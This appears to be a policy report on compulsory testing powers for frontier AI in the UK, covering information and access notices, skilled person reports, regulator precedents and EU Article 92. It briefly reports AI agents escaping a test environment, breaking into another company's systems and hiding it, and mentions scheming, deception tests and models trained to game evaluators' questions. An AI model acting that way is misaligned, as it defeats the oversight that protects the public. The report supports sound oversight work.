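# Compulsion and enforcement tools for a UK frontier AI testing regime

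## The voluntary system and what legal powers would add

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the UK government body that tests advanced AI for dangerous abilities. Its staff try to examine each frontier model (a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time) before the developer releases it. They assess, for instance, how far a model could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. Developers take part voluntarily. No Act of Parliament obliges them to hand over a model, wait for the results, or change anything in response.

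Parliament could pass a law on frontier AI testing that borrows from the compulsory powers British regulators have held for years. Ofcom uses such powers on online platforms, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) on companies that may be harming competition, and the Financial Conduct Authority on financial firms. Depending on the statute, these regulators can demand documents, search premises, forbid a practice or impose a fine. The difficulty is that most of the companies a testing law would bind are American or Chinese, and some of them already cooperate with AISI a good deal without one.

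### How AISI gets its models

Rishi Sunak's government set up AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it took its present name in 2025. According to Rough (2026) in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, its main job is to test new models before and after release. For the tests before release, the developer gives AISI's staff access to the model, and they tell the developer what they found so that it can fix the weaknesses. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit these tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities but warn that the whole arrangement depends on the companies' goodwill.

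That goodwill lapsed for a time in September 2026. Early that month, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time the company had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). Anthropic had designed the model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, where misuse could do great damage, and offered it only to a set of US organisations. In the same week, AISI tested OpenAI's new model, Astra. Both models were of obvious interest to AISI, but the law let each company decide whether to submit its own.

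On 25 September, Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reported that AISI would get neither company's new models. In October, The Straits Times's *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relayed an explanation from the Telegraph, which reported that the Trump administration had asked developers not to share new models with AISI before release, and had now dropped the request. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced on 12 October that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, after work with the developers and the US government. On 3 December, a Foreign Office minister told an MP in a written parliamentary exchange that AISI "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (Reed and Elmore, *USA*, 2026).

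AISI lost access and regained it within weeks. British ministers could lobby for access to be restored but had no power to order it. The loss raised fears in the UK at the time that only the US government would review frontier AI, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*.

Outright refusal is the most visible way for the arrangement to fail, but it can also fail when a developer agrees to testing. The developer can give AISI access only three days before an announced launch, leaving staff to run whatever tests they can fit in. Or it can give them all the time they ask for, receive a worrying result and release the model anyway. AISI can tell the company and ministers about the result, but it can do nothing more. In October, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, advised developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not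 release the system", but he had no power to order them to comply.

### From a manifesto promise to a minister's refusal

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and according to Rough, that year's King's Speech contained a similar commitment. No bill followed, and Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025) reported that Liz Kendall, the technology secretary in Keir Starmer's government, had all but confirmed that none would. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026, which set the programme for the current session of Parliament, included no AI bill, and Andy Burnham's government has not revived the idea.

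The closest existing power is section 248 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly on the harms of illegal AI-generated content. Ministers had not used it when Rough wrote in October. Given that focus, it seems a doubtful basis for making a company submit an unreleased model to tests of its hacking capabilities.

Events in the summer and autumn revived the subject. In one incident that Rough describes, AI agents running on an OpenAI model escaped their test environment during an internal evaluation, broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and tried to hide what they had done. In September the Labour MP Alex Sobel brought forward a private member's bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain. The government would not support the bill but was exploring narrower measures against national security risks,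 according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) the following week. Its members want a new oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the entire AI supply chain, as summarised in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026).

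Ministers kept their options open throughout. Narayan (2026) wrote to a select committee chairman on 23 September that the full range of interventions remained under consideration. Three weeks later he promised to "legislate wherever necessary", while the Cabinet Office spoke of strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before Parliament, to address risks from AI agents.

On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the fullest official account so far of what the voluntary system lacks. The committee, chaired by the Labour MP Liam Byrne, scrutinises the department responsible for business and science. Its report lists ten gaps. Britain has no definition of acceptable harm or risk, no controls on how developers train models and use them internally, no requirement for evidence of safety before release, no compulsory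 reporting of incidents, and too few safeguards for releases that cannot be reversed. No public body has a statutory power to get access to a model, nobody independently verifies companies' safety claims, and no one can restrict or halt a deployment. People harmed by AI have weak routes to compensation, and whistleblowers have weak protection.

The committee wrote that "AISI is not a regulator" and warned that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither early access to models nor any action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. It said the government, which answers to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept. If Parliament creates powers to stop a deployment, there is a practical case for giving them to a body other than AISI. Developers have shown AISI their unreleased models partly because AISI could not punish them for what its scientists found, and they may be less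 candid with a body that can.

### Would a law cost Britain its access?

On 6 December, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a testing duty because he thought Britain might lose access to AI models. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the BBC Britain might find it had "lost access to the frontier models" if it took such a legal step. The article also reports him saying that no single country could pass such a law on its own, and that having rules but no one to regulate is as bad as having many players and no rules. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying that it is "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear.

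Losing access could mean that British customers are unable to buy the newest models, or that AISI can no longer examine them early. Constantin, citing the Guardian, reports that officials also fear the second, because creating a new regulator could end AISI's early access to American tools. That would be a serious loss. AISI recently found that two OpenAI tools had broken its hardest hacking test in five hours, and without early access the government would learn of such things later, possibly from an attack. On this view, a testing duty could leave Britain knowing less about the risk without reducing it, because criminals abroad can use a model to attack British hospitals even if nobody in Britain can buy it.

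Byrne replies that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Foreign medicines and cars must already meet British rules to be sold there. Developers have also kept selling in the European Union, whose AI Act places binding duties on the makers of general-purpose models, although the EU is a far bigger market to give up.

September's events give some support to each man. AISI lost its access when Britain had no testing law, so doing without a law does not guarantee access. But it reportedly lost that access because the US government had asked the companies to withhold their models, and a developer choosing between a British legal notice and an American request might well side with its home government. Over the summer, as Jones recounts, the US had gone further and banned exports of an earlier generation of Mythos. It later lifted the ban, but no British statute can override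 a ban of that kind.

Byrne's reply also has a limit: a duty tied to British sales would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which was not on sale in Britain when it was released. Parliament would have to tie the duty to something else, such as a developer's British office or its other British business, or accept that some models would reach AISI late or never.

Reynolds's prediction remains untested, and much depends on what the law would require. A developer that left the British market would lose all its British revenue every year, a much greater loss than a two-week delay. It might well accept the delay, particularly if other governments required something similar, but still leave if Britain required an official licence for every model.

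### The parts of an enforcement regime

In this report, "the testing authority" means whichever public body a statute would charge with testing frontier models. Parliament might give the job to AISI, to an existing regulator or to a new one. For the authority's work to be compulsory in practice, the statute would need five parts.

| Part | What it is | What it could be in a testing law |
|---|---|---|
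| Duty | A rule that a company must do something, or must not do it | Give the authority access to each frontier model a set number of days before release |
| Power to find out | A right to demand documents, explanations, access or entry | Make the developer hand over its own test results, or let officials run theirs |
| Power to stop | A right to order a company to wait, to limit a product or to withdraw it | Hold back the release until the tests are finished |
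| Sanction | A penalty for disobedience | Fine the company, or prosecute it |
| Appeal | A route by which the company can have a court or tribunal examine a decision | Contest an order that holds back a release |

Most of the committee's ten gaps belong to the first three rows. None of the committee's headings covers fines or appeals, though a regime would need both.

Leaving out one part can make the others ineffective, as the Mythos 5.1 release can illustrate. Suppose that in 2025 Parliament had allowed ministers to fine any AI company that failed to cooperate with AISI, but had not defined cooperation. If ministers tried to fine Anthropic for releasing the model without submitting it to AISI, the company's lawyers would reply that it regularly cooperates with AISI. They could cite the Cabinet Office, which said in the week the story broke that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with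 industry partners, including Anthropic". The fine would fail because Anthropic had broken no definite rule.

Suppose Parliament required developers to submit every model whose hacking ability passed a stated level. Unless officials had a power to find out what a model could do, the developer would decide whether it passed. If the developer decided that it didn't, officials would learn of the model from a blog post on the day of its release. They might suspect that the developer had misjudged the model, but they would have no way to show it.

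Byrne's committee recently ran into this problem. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had studied how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, and had published its report with passages blacked out. Byrne wrote to the company about the redactions on 27 November. White (2026), who runs Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the missing material was commercially sensitive and could help rival developers, and that the committee could not have it. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify. The company's reasons may be good, but it judged them itself. A regulator with statutory powers and a legal obligation of confidence could have read the passages without publishing them.

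The other two parts, a power to delay a launch and prompt review by a judge, matter most when time is short or the facts are in dispute. The authority needs the power to delay because a fine comes after the event, often long after, and a developer with a large launch at stake may decide it is worth paying. Officials may also misread a test result or ask for more than the statute allows, so the company will want a judge to review the order before the delay causes harm.

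### An example developer

Applying the instruments to one hypothetical company, the example developer, makes them easier to compare. The company has its headquarters in the United States and an office in London. Its worldwide revenue is £20 billion a year, of which £600 million, or 3 per cent, comes from the UK. It will release a new frontier model in 21 days. The model is hosted, meaning that it runs on the company's own computers and customers reach it over the internet.

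The testing authority wants two weeks with the model, with its safeguards removed. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. When a model refuses, testers learn that the safeguards worked that time, but little about what the model could do for someone who got around them. Testers can measure that directly if the safeguards are off. The developer offers three days with the version its customers will use, because it has a launch date to keep and does not want anyone else to have a copy of its most valuable product without safeguards.

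Two weeks of testing fit into 21 days only if they begin within the first seven. If they begin at the end of that week, they finish on the day of release, leaving no time for the authority to write up its results or for the company to fix anything. The developer therefore wins any dispute that lasts longer than a week, whoever is right. Under the present system, AISI cannot contest the developer's offer of three days and must either accept it or get nothing.

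In a variant of the example, the company will publish the model's weights, the trained numerical parameters that make it work. Anyone can download and run such an open-weight model. If a serious problem emerges with a hosted model in the second month, the company can still add a filter, cut off a customer or switch the model off. Once the weights are public, anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards, and no order to the developer will bring the copies back. A power to stop would therefore achieve much only in the 21 days before release.

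## Notices requiring information and expert reports

An information notice is a legally binding demand for existing documents, data or explanations. In the dispute over the example developer's launch, the testing authority would probably issue one first. The company has almost certainly run its own hacking and biology tests, and the authority could use a notice to get the results within days, without anyone outside the company accessing the model. A demand to run new tests, or to let officials run them, is an access notice, which places a much heavier burden on the company.

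Officials can also request information informally, and a company can refuse without penalty. Ofcom's *Online Safety Information Powers Guidance* (2025) favours informal requests for background material. When Ofcom intends to rely on an answer in a decision, it generally uses its statutory powers, if only to make the company confirm that the information it volunteered is accurate and complete.

A standing reporting duty, by contrast, requires the company to report certain things, such as every serious safety incident, whether or not an official asks. A testing law would need both a standing duty and a power to send notices, because officials can only write a notice about something they already know a little about. If OpenAI had not disclosed the agents that broke into Hugging Face, UK officials would not have known to ask about them.

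### How Ofcom's notices work

Parliament gave Ofcom unusually full information powers in the Online Safety Act 2023, which covers social media, search engines and pornography sites. Under section 100, Ofcom can serve a notice on the company that runs a service, on businesses that support it (an app store, for example), and on anyone else who appears to have information Ofcom needs. Ofcom can require the recipient to obtain or generate information as well as search its files, and to produce documents even if it keeps them abroad.

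Section 102 requires Ofcom to state in the notice what information it wants, why it needs it, the form and deadline for the response, and the consequences of not complying. The recipient must ensure its answer is accurate in all material respects. Ofcom can also require the company or its officers to explain a document they have produced. This power would be important for AI tests, because scores are hard to interpret without knowing which version of the model the company tested and how many attempts it allowed.

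This process is often slow. Ofcom generally sends a draft first and invites comments on the wording and the timetable. In 2023, it sent TikTok a draft request for figures on 2 June and the final notice on 6 July, then extended the deadline. The last answers arrived on 4 September, 94 days after the draft. On that timetable, the example developer would have released its model more than ten weeks before the last answers arrived. The delay comes mostly from Ofcom's practice, since the Act sets no minimum period for an ordinary notice. Ofcom skips the draft when a request is simple or when a warning might lead someone to destroy documents.

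Under section 103, Ofcom can require the company to name a senior manager who is in a position to ensure that it complies. The company chooses the manager and must tell them what they may face if it fails to comply, including possible prosecution. Ofcom doesn't use this power every time, and it considers the company's record and the burden on the individual when deciding.

Once Ofcom is investigating a possible breach, section 106 allows it to require the company's officers and employees, including former ones who were there at the relevant time, to attend an interview and answer questions. Ofcom usually gives at least seven days' notice, lets the person bring a lawyer, and can hold the interview by video. The power covers people outside the UK, but not the staff of an external evaluator, because they have never worked for the company.

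### How the CMA's and FCA's powers differ

The CMA's newest powers come from the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 (the DMCC Act), which lets it designate the most powerful digital companies and write rules for them. Section 69 resembles Ofcom's section 100, with some useful additions. The CMA can order a company to collect or keep information it would not otherwise have recorded, and if something is missing, the company must state where it is and why it hasn't handed it over. A testing authority might use such an order to stop a developer from deleting its test logs before a launch.

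The CMA's interview power in section 72 lets it question anyone in the UK who has relevant information. It can do so on oath and as soon as it serves the notice. It could therefore question an evaluator's employee in London but not the example developer's chief scientist in the United States. Ofcom's power would reach the scientist but not the evaluator's employee. A testing law could combine the two powers.

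The CMA's older power, section 26 of the Competition Act 1998, also applies to "any person", but only when the CMA is investigating a suspected breach of competition law. That is a poor model for testing because the authority needs to see results before it has reason to suspect anyone. Companies based abroad have also contested section 26 notices in court. Parliament responded by confirming that the CMA can serve notices abroad on companies under investigation, parties to a merger, and anyone with a "UK connection" (McQuail, Ross and colleagues, 2024, *The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*). The example developer's London office should be enough to establish a UK connection.

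Under section 165 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can require the firms it authorises, and some people connected with them, to provide any information it reasonably needs for its work. It does not have to suspect wrongdoing. This works because a financial firm needs the FCA's permission to trade, so the FCA knows whom to ask. Britain has no register of AI developers, so Parliament would have to define which companies must answer or, as with Ofcom, let the testing authority ask anyone.

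### Skilled person reports

Sometimes officials have the documents and still can't judge them. A regulator can then order a skilled person report, in which an outside expert investigates a question the regulator sets, usually at the company's expense.

Under section 104 of the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can appoint the expert itself or require the company to appoint one whom Ofcom has nominated or approved. The company pays the expert directly, and a court can enforce payment. Section 79 of the DMCC Act gives the CMA a similar power, but the CMA must also approve the terms of any appointment the company makes, and when it appoints the expert itself, it can choose whether to charge the company. Under both Acts the expert reports to the regulator. Paying for the work does not entitle the company to withhold an unwelcome finding, and Ofcom typically asks to see a draft.

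The FCA has used this tool for years. According to its *Skilled person reports 2025/26*, it ordered 31 reviews that year, appointing the expert itself in five and leaving the firms to do so in the other 26. Only one review was mainly about technology and information management, while 12 concerned financial crime. The 19 reviews completed that year cost £47.6 million in total, or £2.5 million on average. Costs vary widely, and the FCA's *Information on cost of S166s in the insurance sector in 2025/26* (2026) reports that three insurance reviews cost about £625,000 altogether. Even a £2.5 million review would cost the example developer only 0.4 per cent of its British revenue. Time would be the greater problem, because the authority would have to find an expert, check for conflicts of interest and agree the scope before work began.

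Independent AI evaluators such as METR seem to be natural candidates for the skilled person role. They have the skills, and the role would strengthen their position, because the developer would have a legal duty to help them and could not redact the report before the regulator read it. Showing independence would be harder. Ofcom is unlikely to accept an expert with a conflict of interest, and an evaluator that relies on a developer's goodwill for access to its next model arguably has one, even if it takes no money. An evaluator that has already tested the model would also be reviewing its own work.

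The field is so small that these objections could rule out most qualified people. The authority could reduce the problem by vetting a panel of evaluators in advance and choosing from it itself, rather than letting the developer choose. A panel would also save time, though 21 days would still be tight. Skilled person reports seem better suited to less urgent questions, such as whether a developer's internal safety process works, than to a launch three weeks away.

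Ofcom can order an expert report under section 104 only to look into a possible breach of certain duties in the Act, or the risk of one. If Parliament copied that power into a testing law, it would also have to place a comparable duty on developers, or the regulator would have no grounds to order a report.

### Limits on what a regulator can demand

Legal professional privilege is the firmest limit on information notices. Neither Ofcom nor the CMA can demand confidential communications between lawyers and clients for legal advice, or communications made mainly for litigation. Copying in the legal department doesn't make a test report privileged. Ofcom expects a company that withholds a document as privileged to describe it and explain the claim. But a developer facing a lawsuit could have its lawyers commission the most sensitive tests for use in the case, and might then have a reasonable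 argument for withholding the results, in which case the authority would need to run the same tests itself.

Someone who receives an Ofcom notice can't refuse to answer on the grounds of self-incrimination. Section 120 instead limits how prosecutors can use the answer. They can use it against that person in a prosecution for giving false information. In a prosecution for any other offence, they can use it only if the person contradicts it in evidence and the defence raises the matter. The section applies to criminal proceedings, so it doesn't prevent Ofcom from relying on the answer when it imposes a civil fine.

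Ofcom must also keep its demands proportionate to the use it will make of the information. It considers the burden on the company and whether it could get the same information elsewhere. A demand for every email about the example developer's new model would probably be disproportionate, but a demand for the model's hacking test results would almost certainly be acceptable.

A company must hand over commercially sensitive material, including trade secrets. Ofcom wants the company to mark the specific words or numbers that are confidential and give reasons, because it rarely accepts a blanket claim over a whole document. Section 393 of the Communications Act 2003 makes it a crime to disclose information Ofcom has gathered about a business, unless the business consents or the disclosure serves a purpose listed in the statute. A similar rule would address a developer's fear of disclosure to rivals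 but would do less to protect against hackers, so the authority would be wise not to request copies of anything it could safely read on the developer's own systems, such as detailed instructions for an attack.

Foreign law can also restrict what a company may provide. Ofcom takes such restrictions into account as far as it can, but the company has to identify the law and explain its effect. If a testing authority followed the same practice, an American export ban might excuse a developer, but a White House request, like the one that reportedly ended AISI's access in September, would not.

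### Two wrong answers

Ofcom has fined two large companies for giving inaccurate answers, though neither appears to have lied. It imposed both fines under the video-sharing rules that preceded the Online Safety Act.

The first was TikTok, which Ofcom had asked how many families were using Family Pairing, the app's parental controls, for a report on child safety. According to Ofcom's *Final Decision On the breach and penalty in respect of TikTok’s compliance* (2024), a technical fault had made the figures too low, which made TikTok look worse. A team at the company noticed anomalies on 10 November 2023. Three days later TikTok asked Ofcom in writing to keep the figures confidential, but didn't mention that they might be wrong. It told Ofcom on 1 December, a delay that Ofcom counted as 22 days, and Ofcom had to cut the figures from a report it published two weeks later. TikTok said it had been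 waiting until it had correct numbers. It provided some of those in late March 2024 but could never produce the others.

Ofcom set the penalty at £2.5 million and reduced it to £1.875 million because TikTok admitted liability and settled. The example developer earns more than that in an hour. The penalty would have been significantly higher if TikTok had not reported the error itself, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into TikTok's compliance with a statutory information request* (2023).

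The second was Fenix, the owner of OnlyFans. OnlyFans used software to estimate a new user's age from a photograph, and anyone who appeared younger than a set "challenge age" had to prove they were an adult by other means. Fenix told Ofcom in 2022, and again in 2023, that the challenge age was 23. It was actually 20, because a programmer had entered the wrong number in November 2021. Ofcom's *Final Decision CW/01283/04/24* (2025) records that Fenix learned of the error in January 2024 from a slide in a presentation by the software's supplier. Fenix took 18 days to tell Ofcom, which had already published the wrong figure. In March 2025, two and a half years after the first wrong answer, Ofcom fined Fenix £1.05 million, a figure that includes a 30 per cent discount for settling.

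Ofcom now enforces the newer Act too. Its *Confirmation Decision* found that the provider of fapello.com had failed to comply with a section 100 notice.

A false result about a frontier model could do its damage within days of release, long before anyone noticed the mistake or imposed a fine. In the OnlyFans case, the supplier had the right number all along, which suggests that putting the same question to someone else who knows the answer would be a partial remedy. The TikTok case points to a possible gap in the newer Online Safety Act. Ofcom punished TikTok's delay under a general duty to co-operate fully, but the equivalent duty in section 105 of the Act applies only once Ofcom has opened an investigation. A testing law should therefore oblige developers to report a suspected error at once, before they know the correct answer.

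### When an outside evaluator holds the result

Suppose the example developer hired an American evaluator to test its new model, and the evaluator found that the model could break into a well-defended company network. The only full copy of the report is on the evaluator's computers, and the contract forbids the evaluator from showing it to anyone without the developer's consent.

The authority should start with the developer. A power like the one in section 100 would let it order the developer to obtain the report and hand it over, even if the developer had never asked for a copy. The confidentiality clause protects the developer, so the developer can waive it.

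The authority should also serve a notice on the evaluator, as Ofcom could under the "anyone else" part of section 100, and compare the two copies. Ofcom can serve a notice by email even on an organisation with no British office, but enforcing it is harder. The Online Safety Act's offences for ignoring a notice or giving false information apply only to the company that runs the service, so an evaluator that refused would not commit them. British courts could also do little to an organisation without staff or money in Britain.

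An evaluator that wants to co-operate may still worry that the developer will sue it. An English court would be very unlikely to hold it liable for obeying an Act of Parliament, but the contract may send disputes to an American court, which might disagree. Parliament can't bind American courts, but it can remove the doubt in Britain by providing that a disclosure to the authority breaches no obligation of confidence. Section 114 of the Online Safety Act already gives Ofcom this protection when it passes information to approved regulators overseas.

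### A notice to the example developer

With seven days at most before testing must begin, the authority has no time for a draft, and it needs the most important papers first. In plain words, its notice might read:

> You plan to release a new model in 21 days. We need this information to decide whether to test it before then, and for what. Within three days, send us the results of every test of the model's ability to help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, including tests with the safeguards removed, tests you abandoned and tests that others ran for you. Tell us which version you tested and what you have changed since. By the same deadline, send us any outside evaluator's report in full. If you have no copy, get one. If your contract prevents the evaluator from speaking to us, give your consent in writing. Within seven days, send us the papers your managers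 are using to decide on the release, including written objections from staff. Name a senior manager who can make sure that you comply, and show them this notice. If you don't have something, tell us where you looked. You may withhold legally privileged material, but you must describe it and explain why it is privileged. You may not withhold trade secrets. Mark them, and we will protect them as the law requires. If you suspect that an answer is wrong, tell us within 24 hours, even if you don't yet know the right one. If you ignore this notice, we can fine you. If you knowingly or recklessly give us false information, you commit an offence, and so may the manager you name.

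The developer might truthfully reply that it has never tested the model with its safeguards removed. It would then have fully complied with the notice, but the authority would still not know what the model can do.

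## Notices requiring access to a model for testing

If the example developer has never tested its new model with the safeguards removed, the evidence does not yet exist, and the testing authority would need an access notice to get it. An access notice obliges the developer to run specified tests or to let officials or their experts run them. This testing requires computing power, skilled staff and a version of the model that customers will never use.

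What the authority can learn depends on who runs the tests. If officials run them, they can follow up unexpected results. For example, when a model gets halfway through a hacking exercise, they can give it better tools and try again. If the developer runs tests that the authority has specified, no outsider needs access to the model, but the authority gets results only from the tests it thought of beforehand. It also has to trust that the company tried hard to find dangerous capabilities in its own model.

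### How close Ofcom and the CMA come

Neither regulator can insist on running its own tests on a company's system, although both can demand more than existing documents. Ofcom can order a company to generate information. It can also use section 100 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* to require a company to let an authorised person "view remotely" its systems as they operate, or the results of a test as the company runs it. Ofcom's final guidance covers the use of datasets in such tests and the security of companies' systems, according to SCL's *Ofcom publishes final guidance on information gathering powers*.

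Ofcom's power is only to "view" a test, so an official can specify a test and watch it but has no right to type a question. Ofcom can watch only systems "used by a service", which probably excludes a model that no customer can reach yet. Only companies that run or support a service have to arrange a viewing, so Ofcom could demand an outside evaluator's results but not a live view of its work. Ofcom must also give at least seven days' notice. If a testing law copied that rule, the authority would have to serve its notice on the example developer on the first day, and two weeks of tests would then end on the day of the launch.

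Section 69 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* is more direct. It lets the CMA order a company to "perform a specified demonstration or test", and to "vary their usual conduct" towards some or all users to generate information. The CMA could, for example, tell a search engine to rank results differently for a sample of users and report what those users clicked on. Similar wording in a testing law might let the authority order a developer to switch off its safeguards for a test, though the developer would still run the test.

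Under section 71 of the same Act, titled "Power of access", the CMA can act only after a company has failed to comply with an information notice or to help a skilled person. Even then, its officials may only supervise or observe the company's work. The power covers services and information anywhere in the world, but not equipment or people outside the UK. An authority with the same power could insist on observing the example developer's hosted model from London, but could not require help from the engineer in America who knows how to run it.

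The rules on skilled persons are the closest either Act comes to hands-on testing. Under section 79 of the DMCC Act, a company must give a skilled person whatever access to its services, information and UK staff they reasonably require for their report. If the CMA asked a skilled person to report on what a system can do, they might reasonably need to use it. But this argument relies on general wording, and a developer with a launch at stake would contest it.

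### Are a model's weights "information"?

If the weights count as information, an authority could demand a copy with an ordinary information notice and then test the model however it liked. The Online Safety Act defines information only by saying that it includes documents. The Act requires a company that has recorded something in an illegible form to produce a copy that is legible, or that Ofcom can readily make legible.

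A model's weights arguably pass the literal test, because someone could print out the billions of numbers that make them up, but a reader could not tell from the printout whether the model can break into a network. A developer's lawyers would say that Parliament meant material that informs the official who reads it, and that weights are more like a machine that the official has to switch on. They might add that the DMCC Act has a separate term, "digital content", which *Part 6 General* defines as data that a business produces and supplies in digital form.

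A court could accept either reading. Even if it held that weights were information, Ofcom would struggle to show that copying them was proportionate when tests on the company's own computers would give the same results. A testing law could avoid the dispute by naming weights expressly and by separating the right to examine them from the right to copy them.

### Levels of access

Testers can do useful work without the weights. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often show customers only a summary, so access to the full reasoning is valuable by itself. Testers may also want to fine-tune the model, which means briefly training it further on new examples.

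| Access | What a tester can find out | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | What customers will be able to do, and how easily the safeguards fail | Details of an unannounced product |
| Safeguards removed | What the model could do for someone who got around them | Usable instructions for an attack |
| Visible reasoning | How the model reached its answer, and whether it noticed the test | Text that rivals could use to train their own models |
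| Fine-tuning | Whether extra training strips out the safeguards or brings out hidden abilities | A more dangerous version of the model |
| Weights | What is happening inside the model as it answers | The entire model |

For the example developer's hosted model, the authority should ask for the second and third rows. Customers won't be able to retrain the model unless the company sells that service, and the authority can measure the model's hacking ability without looking inside it.

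Testing the open-weight variant also requires fine-tuning it, because anyone who downloads the model will be able to do the same. The developer's usual objection, that access to the weights would ruin its business, is weaker here because it plans to publish them in three weeks. A leak during testing would still matter, since it would remove the option of cancelling the release.

Secrets can also leak from the testers to the developer. A developer that logs every question the authority asks could train the model to do well on those questions, or to refuse them, and the authority could never use them again. But the same logs help the developer notice if someone is stealing the model. One compromise would be to keep the logs in a sealed store that the developer may open only if it suspects a theft.

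### What developers have already allowed

In February and March 2026, four competing developers gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, more access than the example developer is being asked for. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' full reasoning, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR was examining the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. Because all four accepted the same tester, it is hard to argue that such access is commercially impossible.

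Anthropic went further in October, when its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". The company wanted to narrow the gap between its own and evaluators' understanding of its systems, while keeping commercially sensitive details private.

The first results show that the arrangement is weakest on publication. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Byrne's committee later challenged these redactions. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic had let the evaluators see the evidence, and the dispute was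 over publishing it, so Parliament could set the rules for publication separately from the rules for access.

OpenAI announced its own programme in November. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it names four assessors that work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The programme's protocols cover the scope of the work, a secure on-site environment, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. A British notice would have to cover the same matters.

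Two of the assessors have published their terms. Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months, with access limited by agreed rules. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly is essential. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. Both projects will last much longer than the two weeks the authority wants with the example developer's model, because they cover broader questions. Two weeks may be enough to measure how well a model hacks, but probably not to judge whether its developer can control it.

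NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but that the pilot programme appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors, since nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything, but wrote that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment. Nobody outside the company could enforce that commitment.

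### A British permission and a European power

Britain already has one law about testing AI models. A person who gets a model to produce child sexual abuse images to check its safeguards may commit a crime by making them. In November 2025, ministers proposed to solve this with an amendment to what became the Crime and Policing Act 2026. The amendment would let them designate AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as authorised testers, according to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*.

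The UK Parliament's official note on the amendment on AI testing describes regulations that give authorised people a defence to the relevant offences. A defence protects a tester from prosecution, but it doesn't oblige a developer to give the tester access to a model. A summary in MLex's *AI developers to face new UK testing rules* (2025) described new obligations for developers and a power for testers to inspect models. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* was more accurate in reporting that the government would "allow" companies and charities to test models.

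Parliament could usefully copy the defence into a frontier testing law. An official who gets a model to write working attack software, or to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, shouldn't have to wonder whether this is a crime. But Parliament would have to create the duty to give access from scratch.

The European Union's AI Act allows the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, to evaluate a model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can do this if the company's documents are not enough to show whether the company is obeying the Act, or if the office is investigating a risk serious enough to affect the whole Union. The Commission can then request access through an API, which lets one program send requests to another, or by other means, including access to the source code. The request must state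 the Commission's reasons, a deadline and the possible fines. The power has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*.

The European Commission set out the details in July in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). It can ask for the model's weights, access to the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while using it. It can also ask for everything the developer's own employees can access. The developer must ensure that no technical restriction seriously hampers the evaluation. The Commission can also order the developer to stop recording what the testers do, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation.

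A developer that fails to give access faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. For the example developer, 3 per cent is £600 million, as much as it earns in Britain in a year.

Article 92 doesn't entitle the AI Office to test each new model routinely before launch. The Office must consult a board of member states' representatives before any evaluation, and it needs one of the two grounds. These conditions suit an investigation that lasts months. A British authority that wanted to test every new model before launch would need a simpler trigger, such as the developer's plan to release a frontier model.

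The European rules on outside experts would be worth copying. The Commission can keep a standing list of experts and pick from it without a new selection procedure. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo would both have contracts to declare, but these wouldn't automatically disqualify them.

### Writing the notice

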